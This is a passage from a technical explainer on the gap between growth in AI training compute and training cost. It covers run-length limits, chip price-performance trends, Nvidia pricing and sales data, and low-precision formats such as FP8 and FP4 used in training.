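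With a gap of 1.5, the shares change considerably. Faster chips alone would account for 85% of the gap. Speed and utilization together would multiply to 1.55, slightly more than the whole gap, so chip-hours would have become about 3% more expensive each year. Speed is the main cause with either gap, but whether chip-hours became cheaper or more expensive depends on which gap is used.

### When the gap is an assumption

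Some estimates of training cost cannot measure the gap, because they contain it from the start. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), a forerunner of the study by Cottier and colleagues, is the clearest example. It covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. Its main method calculates cost directly from training compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (price-performance × utilization × lifetime of the hardware)

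Price-performance comes from a trend line fitted to 470 GPUs, whether or not they were used to train the systems in question. The calculation assumes 35% utilization and a two-year hardware lifetime for every system.

With utilization and lifetime fixed, FLOP per dollar can grow only as fast as the GPU trend, which is 0.12 OOM a year, or a factor of 1.32. The result for cost growth is therefore roughly the growth in compute minus that figure:

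0.7 − 0.12 = 0.58 OOM per year

Epoch AI describes its result as a consequence of combining the two trends. The method gives a reasonable estimate of cost, but it assumes the gap between compute and cost rather than measuring it. It would have produced the same gap even if utilization had doubled during the period or large buyers had started to receive discounts.

The published results also show how much a mismatch between samples can matter. The regression gave cost growth of 0.51 OOM a year, not 0.58. Subtracting 0.51 from the compute growth of 0.7 gives a gap of 0.19 OOM, but the method can produce a gap of only 0.12 for any given set of models. The extra 0.07 comes from rounding and from the difference in samples, since the compute trend covers 98 systems and the cost trend covers 124. An error of that size would be more than a quarter of the headline gap of 0.24.

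Epoch's second method uses the price and peak speed of the Nvidia chips that trained each system, so it accounts for developers who used old or expensive hardware. It still assumes the same fixed utilization and lifetime. By this method, costs grew by 0.44 OOM a year across 48 systems. Epoch attributes the difference from 0.51 to the smaller sample. Only six of the 48 were large-scale systems, too few to say much about the frontier.

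*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar subtraction with natural logarithms. It starts from compute growth of 1.31 a year, deducts 0.28 for better GPUs (a factor of 1.32 a year) and treats the remaining 1.03 as growth in investment. Using that investment figure to measure the gap would therefore only return the GPU trend the paper assumed.

### Run length and the cost of buying hardware

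Run length cancels out of the gap only when the cost is amortized. The price of buying a cluster is the same however long the developer uses it. Had OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 190 days instead of 95 on the same chips, its compute would have doubled and its amortized cost would have risen from $40 million to nearly $80 million. The hardware would still have cost about $800 million to buy. For acquisition cost, the formula therefore becomes:

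FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × length of the run in seconds ÷ hardware cost per chip

Longer training runs help to explain why the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew by a factor of 1.9 a year while amortized training cost grew by a factor of 2.4. Pilz and colleagues give this as one reason. Run lengths growing by a factor of 1.4 a year would raise the 1.9 to about 2.7, more than enough to cover the difference. They also cite rising staff costs, but these can't explain the difference because the 2.4 figure covers only hardware and energy.

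Estimates of the growth in run length differ, mainly because they cover different models and periods:

| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | since 2010 | 1.2× |
| Five largest language models at release | since 2020 | 1.4× (90% interval 1.3–1.5) |
| Ten largest models of any kind at release | since 2018 | 1.53× (80% interval 1.37–1.71) |

The growth rate used for run length doesn't change the size of the gap, but it does change how much of the gap each factor explains. If run length grew by 1.4 times a year instead of 1.53, chip-hours grew by 2.37 times a year, almost exactly as fast as cost. Cheaper chip-hours then explain almost none of the gap, and the unexplained share rises from 8% to about a quarter.

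Individual runs suggest that most of the increase in training time came before 2023. Epoch AI lists training times of 4 days for Google's BERT-Large in 2018, 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020, 64 days for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 95 days for GPT-4. The largest runs after that took about as long: 100 days for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 89 for Llama 3.1-405B and 90 for xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025. Grok 3 used almost 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 in slightly less time, so all of that increase came from more chips, faster chips or better use of them.

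### Why very long runs do not pay

There is also an economic limit on the length of a run. A developer that waits before buying hardware gets better chips for its money, but has less time to use them before a given deadline. Sevilla and colleagues turned this trade-off into a simple model. Suppose that the price-performance of hardware grows exponentially at a rate *g*, and that a developer buys its chips when the run begins and trains for a time *L* until the deadline. The total FLOP per dollar is then proportional to:

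*L* × e^(−*gL*)

A longer run increases *L* but means buying chips earlier, when they are worse. The exponential term represents this disadvantage. The product is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ *g*. With price-performance growing at 0.28 a year in natural logarithms, the best length is about 3.6 years.

Better training methods shorten this considerably. If the developer has to settle on its methods at the start, waiting also gives it better methods, and their rate of improvement adds to *g*. Epoch's more recent figures are a threefold yearly gain from better methods and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware:

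*L* = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.71 years

The estimated limit on run length is 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months that mostly reflects uncertainty about training methods. Epoch AI projected that frontier language models would reach this limit around May 2027 if run lengths kept growing by a factor of 1.4 each year, though the date could be anywhere from August 2025 to September 2029.

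Growing budgets could shorten the best run length further, since a developer that waits may have more money to spend. In the original calculation, which assumed slower progress in training methods, adding budget growth reduced the limit from 1.2 years to 6.5 months. But a developer can spend new money on extra chips during a run, which weakens the reason to wait. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case that allows for this and found a best length of 10.2 months.

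The model works better as a rough upper limit on the length of a training run than as a description of how developers plan. It counts the full price of the hardware toward a single run, as acquisition cost does, even though the chips remain useful afterwards. It also assumes smooth progress, but new chips arrive a year or more apart, so waiting a few months may not bring better hardware. Developers that rent have more reason to wait and then train briefly on many chips, a case that Sevilla and colleagues did not study in depth. A few runs have exceeded the limit, including OpenAI's 296-day training of OpenAI Five, a game-playing system, in 2018 and 2019.

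Lengthening training runs from 90 days to 8.6 months is less than a threefold increase, and it can happen only once. Measured by acquisition cost, the gap between compute growth and cost growth is 4.2 ÷ 2.5, or about 1.7. If longer runs contributed a factor of 1.4 to that, the gap would shrink to 1.2 once run lengths stopped growing. Developers would then have to increase hardware spending by 3.5 times a year, instead of 2.5, to keep increasing compute by 4.2 times a year.

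## Computing power per dollar of chip

Price-performance is a chip's peak speed divided by its price, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. An A100 that costs $15,000 and has a peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s provides 21 billion FLOP/s per dollar. An H100 that costs $30,000 and has a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s provides 33 billion. The H100 is roughly three times as fast, but its price-performance is only 1.6 times as high because it costs twice as much.

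By most estimates, the price-performance of chips grows 30 to 40% a year. If utilization and the age of the chips stay the same, the cost of a chip-hour is nearly a fixed fraction of the chip's price, so FLOP per dollar of training grows almost as fast as price-performance.

### What raises and lowers it

Part of the improvement comes from fitting more transistors on a chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 chips released since 2010, found that the number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years. Peak 32-bit speed doubled faster, every 2.3 years, so transistor counts don't explain all of the increase in speed. Clock speeds hardly changed, and silicon area grew only slightly, because the machines that print chips can't make a single piece larger than 858 square millimeters.

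Nvidia got around that limit with Blackwell by joining two pieces of silicon in one package. That can double the speed of what Nvidia calls a chip, but it does little to improve computing power per dollar, since the buyer pays for both pieces.

Specialized circuits do more arithmetic per clock cycle than ordinary ones. Each tensor core in Nvidia's V100 performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, while an ordinary core performs one of each. Nvidia has also given less chip space to functions that AI developers rarely need, such as 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often use but AI training does not need. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since.

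On the other side of the ratio, the price depends heavily on the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the standard Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, with a range of $5,700 to $7,300, and puts Nvidia's margin on its GPUs at about 75%. The price follows from those two numbers:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin) = $6,400 ÷ 0.25 = $25,600

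At a 50% margin, the same chip would sell for $12,800, and its price-performance would double. A constant 75% margin makes chips expensive but doesn't slow the growth of price-performance. A rise from 60% to 75% would slow it, because the price would go up by 60% with no change in the chip.

A high margin also multiplies the cost of parts such as memory and packaging. The H200 is an H100 with 61 gigabytes more memory, which adds about $1,000 to its production cost. If Nvidia applies its usual margin to that memory, the buyer pays about $4,000 more for a chip with the same peak speed.

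### Long-run trends

The GPU trend that Epoch AI used in its early cost estimates comes from an Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.5 years. For chips used in machine learning, *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. The table converts these and related estimates to yearly growth:

| Hardware | Period | Format | Growth per year | Interval |
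|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 29–36% (95%) |
| 26 of these, used for machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% | 25–57% (95%) |
| 57 of these, each the best value of its month | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% | 22–31% (95%) |
| 91 of these, with known 16-bit speeds | 2006–2021 | 16-bit | 35% | 21–51% (95%) |
| 33 machine-learning chips | 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% | 27–54% (90%) |
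| 68 Nvidia data-center GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% | |
| The same 68 GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% | |

The first four rows come from the study of 470 GPUs and the last two from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

Epoch AI thinks the rate for all 470 GPUs is the best guide to technical progress. The rate for machine-learning GPUs may be higher only because researchers switched from mediocre chips to good ones, and the difference between the two rates is not statistically significant. Whether chips improved or researchers chose better ones hardly matters for the gap between compute and cost, because a developer that switches to better-value chips gets more FLOP per dollar either way.

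The more serious problem is that most of these figures measure only 32-bit arithmetic. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) does the same, with a note that modern training typically uses faster, lower-precision formats. A 32-bit trend leaves out the gains from shorter number formats and most of the gains from tensor cores. On average, machine-learning chips are about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores as with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the H100 is about 15 times as fast.

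Comparing chips only at 32 bits can even rank them in the wrong order. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best 32-bit price-performance in 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, another gaming card, offered about ten times as much speed per dollar for 4-bit integers. Neither is much use for training a frontier model, which also needs large memories and fast links between chips. An H100 can exchange data with neighboring chips at 900 gigabytes per second, seven times the speed of the standard connection in ordinary computers. Part of its price pays for that speed, which price-performance does not measure.

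Del Sozzo and colleagues tried to correct for the choice of format. They looked only at Nvidia's data-center GPUs and used tensor-core speeds for chips that had them. At 16 bits they found growth of 41% a year, against 30% in Epoch AI's data. But chips made before 2016 had no hardware support for 16-bit numbers, so they used 32-bit speeds for those. Their 41% therefore includes the one-time gains from adding 16-bit arithmetic and then tensor cores. At 32 bits they found 31%, almost the same as the headline rate in Epoch AI's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024).

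Launch prices are also hard to determine. Nvidia rarely announces an official price for its best chips, and large buyers negotiate. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their 102 GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find a price.

### From the P100 to Blackwell

The table compares successive generations of Nvidia's leading chips to show where the gains came from. It uses 16-bit speeds and approximate prices for a single chip, not adjusted for inflation. The GB200 is a B200 sold in a rack with Nvidia's own central processors, and each B200 in the rack is rated about 10% faster than a standalone one.

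| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Price | Speed, relative to previous chip | Price, relative to previous chip | Speed per dollar, relative to previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | $5,700 | | | |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | $11,500 | 6.6× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | $15,000 | 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.9× |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | $30,000 | 3.2× | 2.0× | 1.6× |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | $37,000 | 2.5× | 1.2× | 2.0× |

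The H100 and GB200 prices are close to the middle of Epoch AI's ranges, which are $27,000 to $35,000 for the H100 and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200. The P100 and V100 prices are rougher. An error in the V100 price would change the gains from the P100 to the V100 and from the V100 to the A100, but not the total gain from the P100 to the A100.

Each generation of chip cost more than the last but delivered more computing power per dollar. The largest gain by far came between the P100 and the V100, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores. From the V100 to the H100, computing power per dollar tripled in about five years, or only 23% a year. Speed rose almost eightfold over that period, but higher prices offset much of the gain.

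The gain in speed per dollar from the A100 to the H100 depends on which prices one uses. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the H100s inside a complete server cost $24,000 each. At that price, speed per dollar doubled instead of rising 1.6-fold. The gain is larger still for complete servers. Nvidia's own A100 server had a list price of about $25,000 per chip, and H100 servers generally sold for about $35,000 per chip, so speed per dollar of server rose 2.3-fold. Epoch AI uses server prices to compare chip generations because developers need complete servers.

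The cost estimates behind the gap also depend on server prices. Cottier and colleagues' standard mark-up of 1.64 would put an H100 server at $49,000 per chip, well above what buyers paid. A fixed mark-up can therefore understate the growth in FLOP per dollar when chip prices rise faster than the price of the rest of the server.

### What buyers got from 2023 to 2025

In 2026, Epoch AI measured computing power per dollar by weighting each chip by the money spent on it, so that a chip that sold in the millions counts for more than one that hardly sold. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by their combined price, in constant 2025 dollars. The series covers 24 chips: seven from Nvidia, seven from AMD, six from Google, two from Huawei and one each from Amazon and Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch uses one representative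 price per chip, except for the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. For Google's and Amazon's chips, it uses what those companies pay their suppliers.

The speed unit is unusual. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, a measure that the US government introduced for its export controls. For the H100 the calculation is:

16-bit: 990 trillion × 16 = 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second

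8-bit: 1,980 trillion × 8 = 15,840 trillion bit-operations per second

Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed, so the product of length and speed stays the same. This product can therefore be used to compare chips built for different number formats, without counting a switch to shorter numbers as an improvement in itself.

Measured this way, a dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. Epoch's fitted trend rises 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. A trend fitted only to Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300 rises 48% a year, so Google's and Amazon's cheap in-house chips do not explain the growth.

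Computing power per dollar of chip grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, because the H100 dominated sales and had no successor. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

### The GB300 and 4-bit arithmetic

By the end of 2025, more than half of the spending went to the GB300, an upgraded GB200 that first shipped in the middle of that year. In Epoch AI's series, the GB300 offers about a third more speed per dollar than the GB200, entirely because of its 4-bit arithmetic.

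SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the standalone B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second for 4-bit numbers and the standalone B300 at 13,500 trillion. At 8 bits, both chips run at 4,500 trillion. Del Sozzo and colleagues give that figure for the B300 and note that its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, instead of the usual two. The B200 follows the usual pattern, so its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed.

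Epoch's unit uses a chip's highest bit-weighted speed across number formats, which for the GB300 is its 4-bit speed. The GB300 costs 10 to 20% more than the GB200 but is no faster at 8 or 16 bits, so it provides 9 to 17% less computing power per dollar in those formats. Its larger memory may make up for that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the series, compares chips by their 8-bit speed, on the grounds that major developers now widely train in 8-bit formats.

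Epoch publishes quarterly spending and price-performance figures, so readers can recalculate the average using the GB200's speed for the GB300. In the table, 1.00 is the price-performance of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Spending (2025 dollars) | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Speed per dollar | With the GB300 at the GB200's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $3.8 billion | 0% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
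| Late 2023 | $15.5 billion | 0% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Spring 2024 | $26.9 billion | 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | $38.5 billion | 20% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Early 2025 | $42.0 billion | 47% | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Spring 2025 | $42.9 billion | 60% | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| Summer 2025 | $50.9 billion | 72% | 2.27 | 1.91 |
| Late 2025 | $60.1 billion | 79% | 2.32 | 1.91 |

With this change, the fitted growth rate for the whole period falls from 49% to 40% a year.

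Both rates overstate the growth because a straight line fitted to a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise is steeper than a line between the two ends. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance grew by 40% a year, or by 31% if the GB300 is counted at the GB200's speed. The lower figure is about the same as the long-run trend. Most of the large jump that came with Blackwell made up for the flat period before it.

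### Evidence from whole clusters

Developers train models on clusters, so a whole cluster's speed per dollar is more relevant to a training run than a single chip's. Pilz and colleagues estimated that clusters' 16-bit speed per dollar grew by a factor of 1.36 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.29 to 1.42. This is slightly above the 1.32 implied by their separate trends for speed and cost. For company-owned clusters, the figure is 1.33. The estimate rose to 1.51 when the researchers used each cluster's fastest number format, because that also counts the speed gained by moving to 8-bit numbers.

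These results are less independent of chip prices than they seem. Where nobody had published a cluster's cost, Pilz and colleagues estimated it:

cost = number of chips × latest known chip price × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The first two multipliers are Cottier and colleagues' mark-ups for the server and the network, and the third is a 15% bulk discount. All three are the same for every cluster, so they cancel out of any growth rate, leaving only the price-performance of the chips. The cluster data show which chips the largest buyers installed and when, but not whether servers, networks or discounts have changed.

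Published costs are also imperfect evidence, since most come from government projects with unusually good terms. Summit, the leading machine of early 2019, used almost 28,000 V100s and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, or 17 billion FLOP/s per dollar, but the laboratory that bought it reportedly got its GPUs at close to half price. xAI's Colossus, the leading machine of March 2025, had 200,000 H100s and H200s and an estimated cost of $7 billion, or 28 billion FLOP/s per dollar. That is an improvement of only 60% in six years. If Summit had cost twice as much, the improvement would have been 3.3-fold, close to the threefold gain from the V100 to the H100 at launch prices.

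If the cluster rate of 1.36 is right, price-performance at a fixed number format accounts for about three quarters of a gap of 1.5, or a little over half of a gap of 1.75.

### Chips sold and chips used for training

A good objection to using sales data to explain the gap is that the chips buyers receive in a given quarter are not the ones that trained the frontier models released that quarter. Buyers first have to install the chips, and training a model and preparing it for release take months more. Many of the chips never train a frontier model, because their owners use them to serve customers.

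A new chip can dominate sales well before it provides most of the computing power in use. In Epoch AI's sales data, the H100 accounted for more than half of the computing power sold by the second quarter of 2023. In the clusters that Pilz and colleagues recorded, it passed half of the installed computing power only around July 2024, partly because older chips stayed in service. Grok 3, which was trained on a cluster of H100s and H200s called Colossus, came out in February 2025. In that quarter, almost half of the money spent on new chips went to the newer GB200.

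A constant delay would shift the curve to the right without changing its long-run slope, but it makes a large difference over a few years. Most frontier models released up to early 2025 fall on the flat part of the curve, and the gains from Blackwell could reach training runs only later in 2025 and in 2026.

We can roughly allow for the delay by averaging over all chips sold since the start of 2023 instead of those sold in the latest quarter. On the same scale as the table, that average was 0.88 at the end of 2023, 1.04 at the end of 2024 and 1.61 at the end of 2025. It grew by 35% a year over those two years, while the figure for newly bought chips grew by 61% a year.

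Sales to the Chinese market also distort the series a little. The H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with export controls, offers only about a third of the H100's speed per dollar. It accounted for a tenth of all spending in 2024 and almost disappeared in 2025, after the US government stopped its export. Excluding the H20, chips bought in 2025 offered 83% more speed per dollar than those bought in 2024, rather than 91% more.

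Cottier and colleagues' cost estimates assume a fixed depreciation rate, which obscures such flat periods. In these estimates, a developer that trains on the same A100s a year later pays 28% less per chip-hour, so its FLOP per hardware dollar rises by 38%, even if no better chip has come onto the market. In 2023 and early 2024, when new chips improved by only 6% a year, the method would still have shown substantial growth in FLOP per dollar for anyone who kept using old ones.

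### Chips shipping in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 because its sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. By then the move to Blackwell was nearly over. Price-performance rose only about 2% in the last quarter of 2025, or not at all if the GB300 is counted at the GB200's speed. If the money spent on Nvidia's other listed chips that quarter had gone to GB300s instead, average price-performance would have been only 7% higher. Any larger improvement in 2026 would have to come from newer chips, lower prices or more spending on cheaper in-house chips.

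The GB300's price is the best guide to what Nvidia's customers were paying at the start of 2026. Epoch AI puts it at $38,000 to $49,000 per chip. Complete racks of 72 cost more per chip because they include other equipment. HSBC estimated about $3 million per rack, or $42,000 per chip. Apple, a comparatively small buyer, reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million per rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per chip.

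With a margin of around 75%, Nvidia could cut prices substantially if competition forced it to. Memory costs, however, push prices up. AI chips use memory that generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, and a B300 has about 270 gigabytes of it. If the price of memory rose from $15 to $30 per gigabyte, the chip would cost about $4,000 more to make. At the same margin, its price would rise by $16,000, or more than a third, although Nvidia could absorb some of the increase.

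Sales to China could also lower the average for 2026 without affecting frontier developers elsewhere. The US government decided in December 2025 to allow exports of the H200, and Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than two million of them for 2026, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At about $26,000 each, these chips would cost roughly $50 billion in total and provide less than half the GB300's speed per dollar. If other spending continued at the rate of late 2025, the orders would lower the 2026 average by about a tenth.

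Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that past rates of improvement will last. Much of the recent gain in speed came from using number formats with fewer bits and from putting several pieces of silicon in one package, and they expect diminishing returns from both.

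## Lower-precision arithmetic

A chip can perform more operations per second when each number has fewer bits. In 2016, developers trained most large models with 32-bit numbers. They have since moved to 16 bits and, increasingly, to 8 or even 4. Each move raises FLOP per dollar on the same hardware, but by much less than the speedups listed on specification sheets.

### How a computer stores a number

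A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, a few bits give the exponent, and the rest give the digits, called the fraction. The exponent bits determine the range, the span between the smallest and largest numbers the format can hold. The fraction bits determine the precision, or how close together neighboring numbers are.

| Format | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest number | Smallest positive number | Gap between neighbors, at most | π as stored |
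|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 + 23 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.00001% | 3.1415927 |
| FP16 | 5 + 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.1% | 3.140625 |
| BF16 | 8 + 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.8% | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 + 3 | 448 | 0.002 | 12.5% | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 + 2 | 57,344 | 0.000015 | 25% | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 + 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 50% | 3 |

The ranges for 8 bits and above come from *the state of fp8 training* (2025), a set of research notes. The gaps exclude the smallest numbers in each format, which are further apart. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision. Google designed BF16 for its TPUs to have the same range as FP32 but less precision. FP4 can hold only zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives.

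Shorter numbers need smaller circuits because a multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication. FP32 has 24 significant bits and BF16 has 8, counting the leading 1 that neither format stores, so a multiplication takes 576 bit-by-bit products in FP32 and 64 in BF16. The whole chip speeds up by less than nine times because it also has to add up results and move data. But the same memory and wiring can deliver twice as many 16-bit numbers per second as 32-bit ones.

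### One training step in mixed precision

Developers rarely use a single format for everything. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, described the method on which later ones build. It does most of the arithmetic in FP16 and keeps FP32 for the parts where rounding does damage. One training step goes as follows:

1. The chip makes an FP16 copy of the model's parameters, or weights. The original "master" weights stay in FP32.
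2. It multiplies the training examples by the FP16 weights, layer by layer, to produce predictions. It adds up the products in FP32.
3. It computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and multiplies it by a constant such as 1,024.
4. It works backwards through the layers in FP16 to find the gradients, which show how the loss would change with each weight. All of them are now 1,024 times too large.
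5. It converts the weight gradients to FP32 and divides them by 1,024.
6. It uses them to adjust the FP32 master weights.

The multiplication in step 3, known as loss scaling, stops small gradients from being rounded to zero. A gradient of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ is too small for FP16, but multiplying it by 1,024 gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can hold. The division in step 5 then restores the gradient's true size. Narang and colleagues trained an image-recognition model that failed completely in FP16 without scaling but matched its FP32 accuracy with a scaling factor of only 8.

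The master weights keep small updates from being lost to rounding. Suppose a weight is 1 and the step should increase it by 0.0001. The next FP16 number after 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1, and the weight stays there no matter how many times the step is repeated. In FP32 the small changes add up. When the researchers updated a speech-recognition model's weights directly in FP16, its accuracy was 80% lower than the FP32 version's.

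If the scaling factor is too large, gradients overflow. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual solution, in which the software keeps raising the factor until an overflow occurs and then lowers it. BF16 needs no loss scaling because it has the same exponent range as FP32, which helps explain why it became the standard format for language models.

With 8 or 4 bits, one scaling factor for the whole model is no longer enough, so developers give each small block of numbers its own. In a block whose largest value is 0.012, dividing by 0.002 turns that value into 6, the largest FP4 number, and 0.0058 into 2.9, which rounds to 3. Multiplying 3 by 0.002 gives 0.006, close to the original 0.0058. If the same block also contained an outlier of 1.2, the factor would have to be 0.2, and 0.0058 would become 0.029 and round to zero. Smaller blocks limit the number of values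 that one outlier can distort.

### Fewer bits or better circuits

Epoch AI compared the peak speeds of machine-learning chips in different formats with the same chips' ordinary FP32 speed:

| Format | Average chip | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TF32 on tensor cores | 5× | 7× |
| 16-bit on tensor cores | 8× | 15× |
| 8-bit integers on tensor cores | 13× | 30× |

TF32 is a 19-bit Nvidia format. The bottom row shows the speed for integers, but the H100 runs FP8 at the same speed. An eightfold gain would take about seven years at the long-run rate of improvement in FP32 speed.

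Most of this gain comes from the matrix units, or tensor cores. On the H100, moving from ordinary FP32 to TF32 on tensor cores multiplies the speed by about 7.5. Going from TF32 to 16 bits then doubles it, and going to 8 bits doubles it again. Part of the first increase comes from TF32's shorter fraction, but the matrix units clearly contribute more. Older chips show the same pattern. The P100 had no tensor cores and was only twice as fast at 16 bits as at 32, while its successor, the V100, had them and was eight times as fast.

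The effects of lower precision and tensor cores on training costs are hard to separate completely because tensor cores were built for low-precision arithmetic. A developer who used only FP32 could not have used the V100's tensor cores.

### How quickly developers adopt a format

A new numeric format raises FLOP per dollar only when developers train with it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traced adoption across 837 notable models released since 2008. A language model searched their technical reports and published code and found the training format for 272 of them. It was wrong in 8 of 194 hand-labeled cases.

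Both FP16 and BF16 gained early users within two years, were used in half of new models by about the third year, and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it could be standard by around 2028. Epoch AI thinks 4-bit training may come next but considers its stability an open problem.

Frontier developers probably adopt lower-precision formats faster than this. Models that used a new format early tended to be in the top tenth by training compute for their year, which makes sense because the largest training runs save the most. But the developers of many recent high-profile models do not publish their training format, so data are scarcest for the models that matter most to the gap between cost growth and compute growth.

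Later reports show that FP8 is widely used and that developers have begun using FP4 in large training runs. Meta reportedly used FP8 to train Llama 4, and Cohere reportedly used it to train Command A. DeepSeek built its 2026 model on its existing FP8 training system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company also used FP4 for a component that selects which parts of a long text to read, and in a late stage of training that prepared the model to run in FP4. Nvidia has gone further by using a 4-bit format called NVFP4 for pretraining, the long first phase of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes pretraining in this format on 25 trillion tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Two months later, Nvidia did the same with a model more than four times as large.

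### Why the peak gains shrink

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the peak speed for FP8 is twice that for BF16, and the peak for FP4 is four times as high, or six times on the GB300. Nvidia measured what remained of this when it trained language models with 8 billion parameters on B200 chips:

| Format | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Relative to BF16 | Peak relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | | |
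| FP8, one scale per matrix | 1,547 | 1.33× | 2× |
| FP8, one scale per 32 numbers | 1,540 | 1.32× | 2× |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59× | 4× |

A shorter format speeds up only the large matrix multiplications. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), about software for training the open Olmo models, lists the work that does not get faster: computing the scale factors, converting numbers between formats, rearranging them in memory, communicating between chips, and doing all the arithmetic outside the matrix multiplications. Some of this work is needed only because of the shorter format.

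If the affected multiplications take up a share *f* of the time in BF16 and become *s* times as fast, the whole step speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *s*)

For FP8, with *s* = 2, the measured gain of 1.33 implies that *f* is about one half. With the same *f* and *s* = 4, the formula predicts a gain of 1.6 for FP4, almost exactly what Nvidia measured. The close match is partly luck, because the FP4 run's lower memory use let it process twice as many examples at a time. But the formula shows why the second halving of number length helps less than the first. With *f* at one half, even infinitely fast multiplications would only double training speed.

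Better software can raise that ceiling. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on GB200 chips. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second with BF16 and 27,600 with Nvidia's standard NVFP4 software, which is 1.47 times as fast. Hu then wrote programs that compute the scale factors and pack the numbers while producing them, rather than in separate passes through memory. The fastest version reached 37,900 tokens per second, about twice the speed of BF16. Part of the remaining time is therefore avoidable, although nobody has published similar gains for a frontier-sized run across thousands of chips.

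### DeepSeek-V3

The best-known model trained in FP8 is DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Nvidia's software had supported FP8 since the H100, but according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no open-source large model had previously used it for training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million, a low figure for a model that rivaled the best of its time on many tests.

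DeepSeek used FP8 for the three matrix multiplications in each linear layer, one to compute the layer's output and two to compute gradients. These make up most of the arithmetic. Other parts stayed in BF16 or FP32, including attention (the part that relates words to each other), normalization, the first and last layers, and the master weights. Each group of 128 intermediate results shared a scale factor, as did each block of 128 by 128 weights.

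The H800, the version of the H100 that DeepSeek used, kept only about 14 bits when adding up products of FP8 numbers, which caused errors of almost 2% in test sums of 4,096 terms. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to FP32 after every 128 terms. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from training in BF16.

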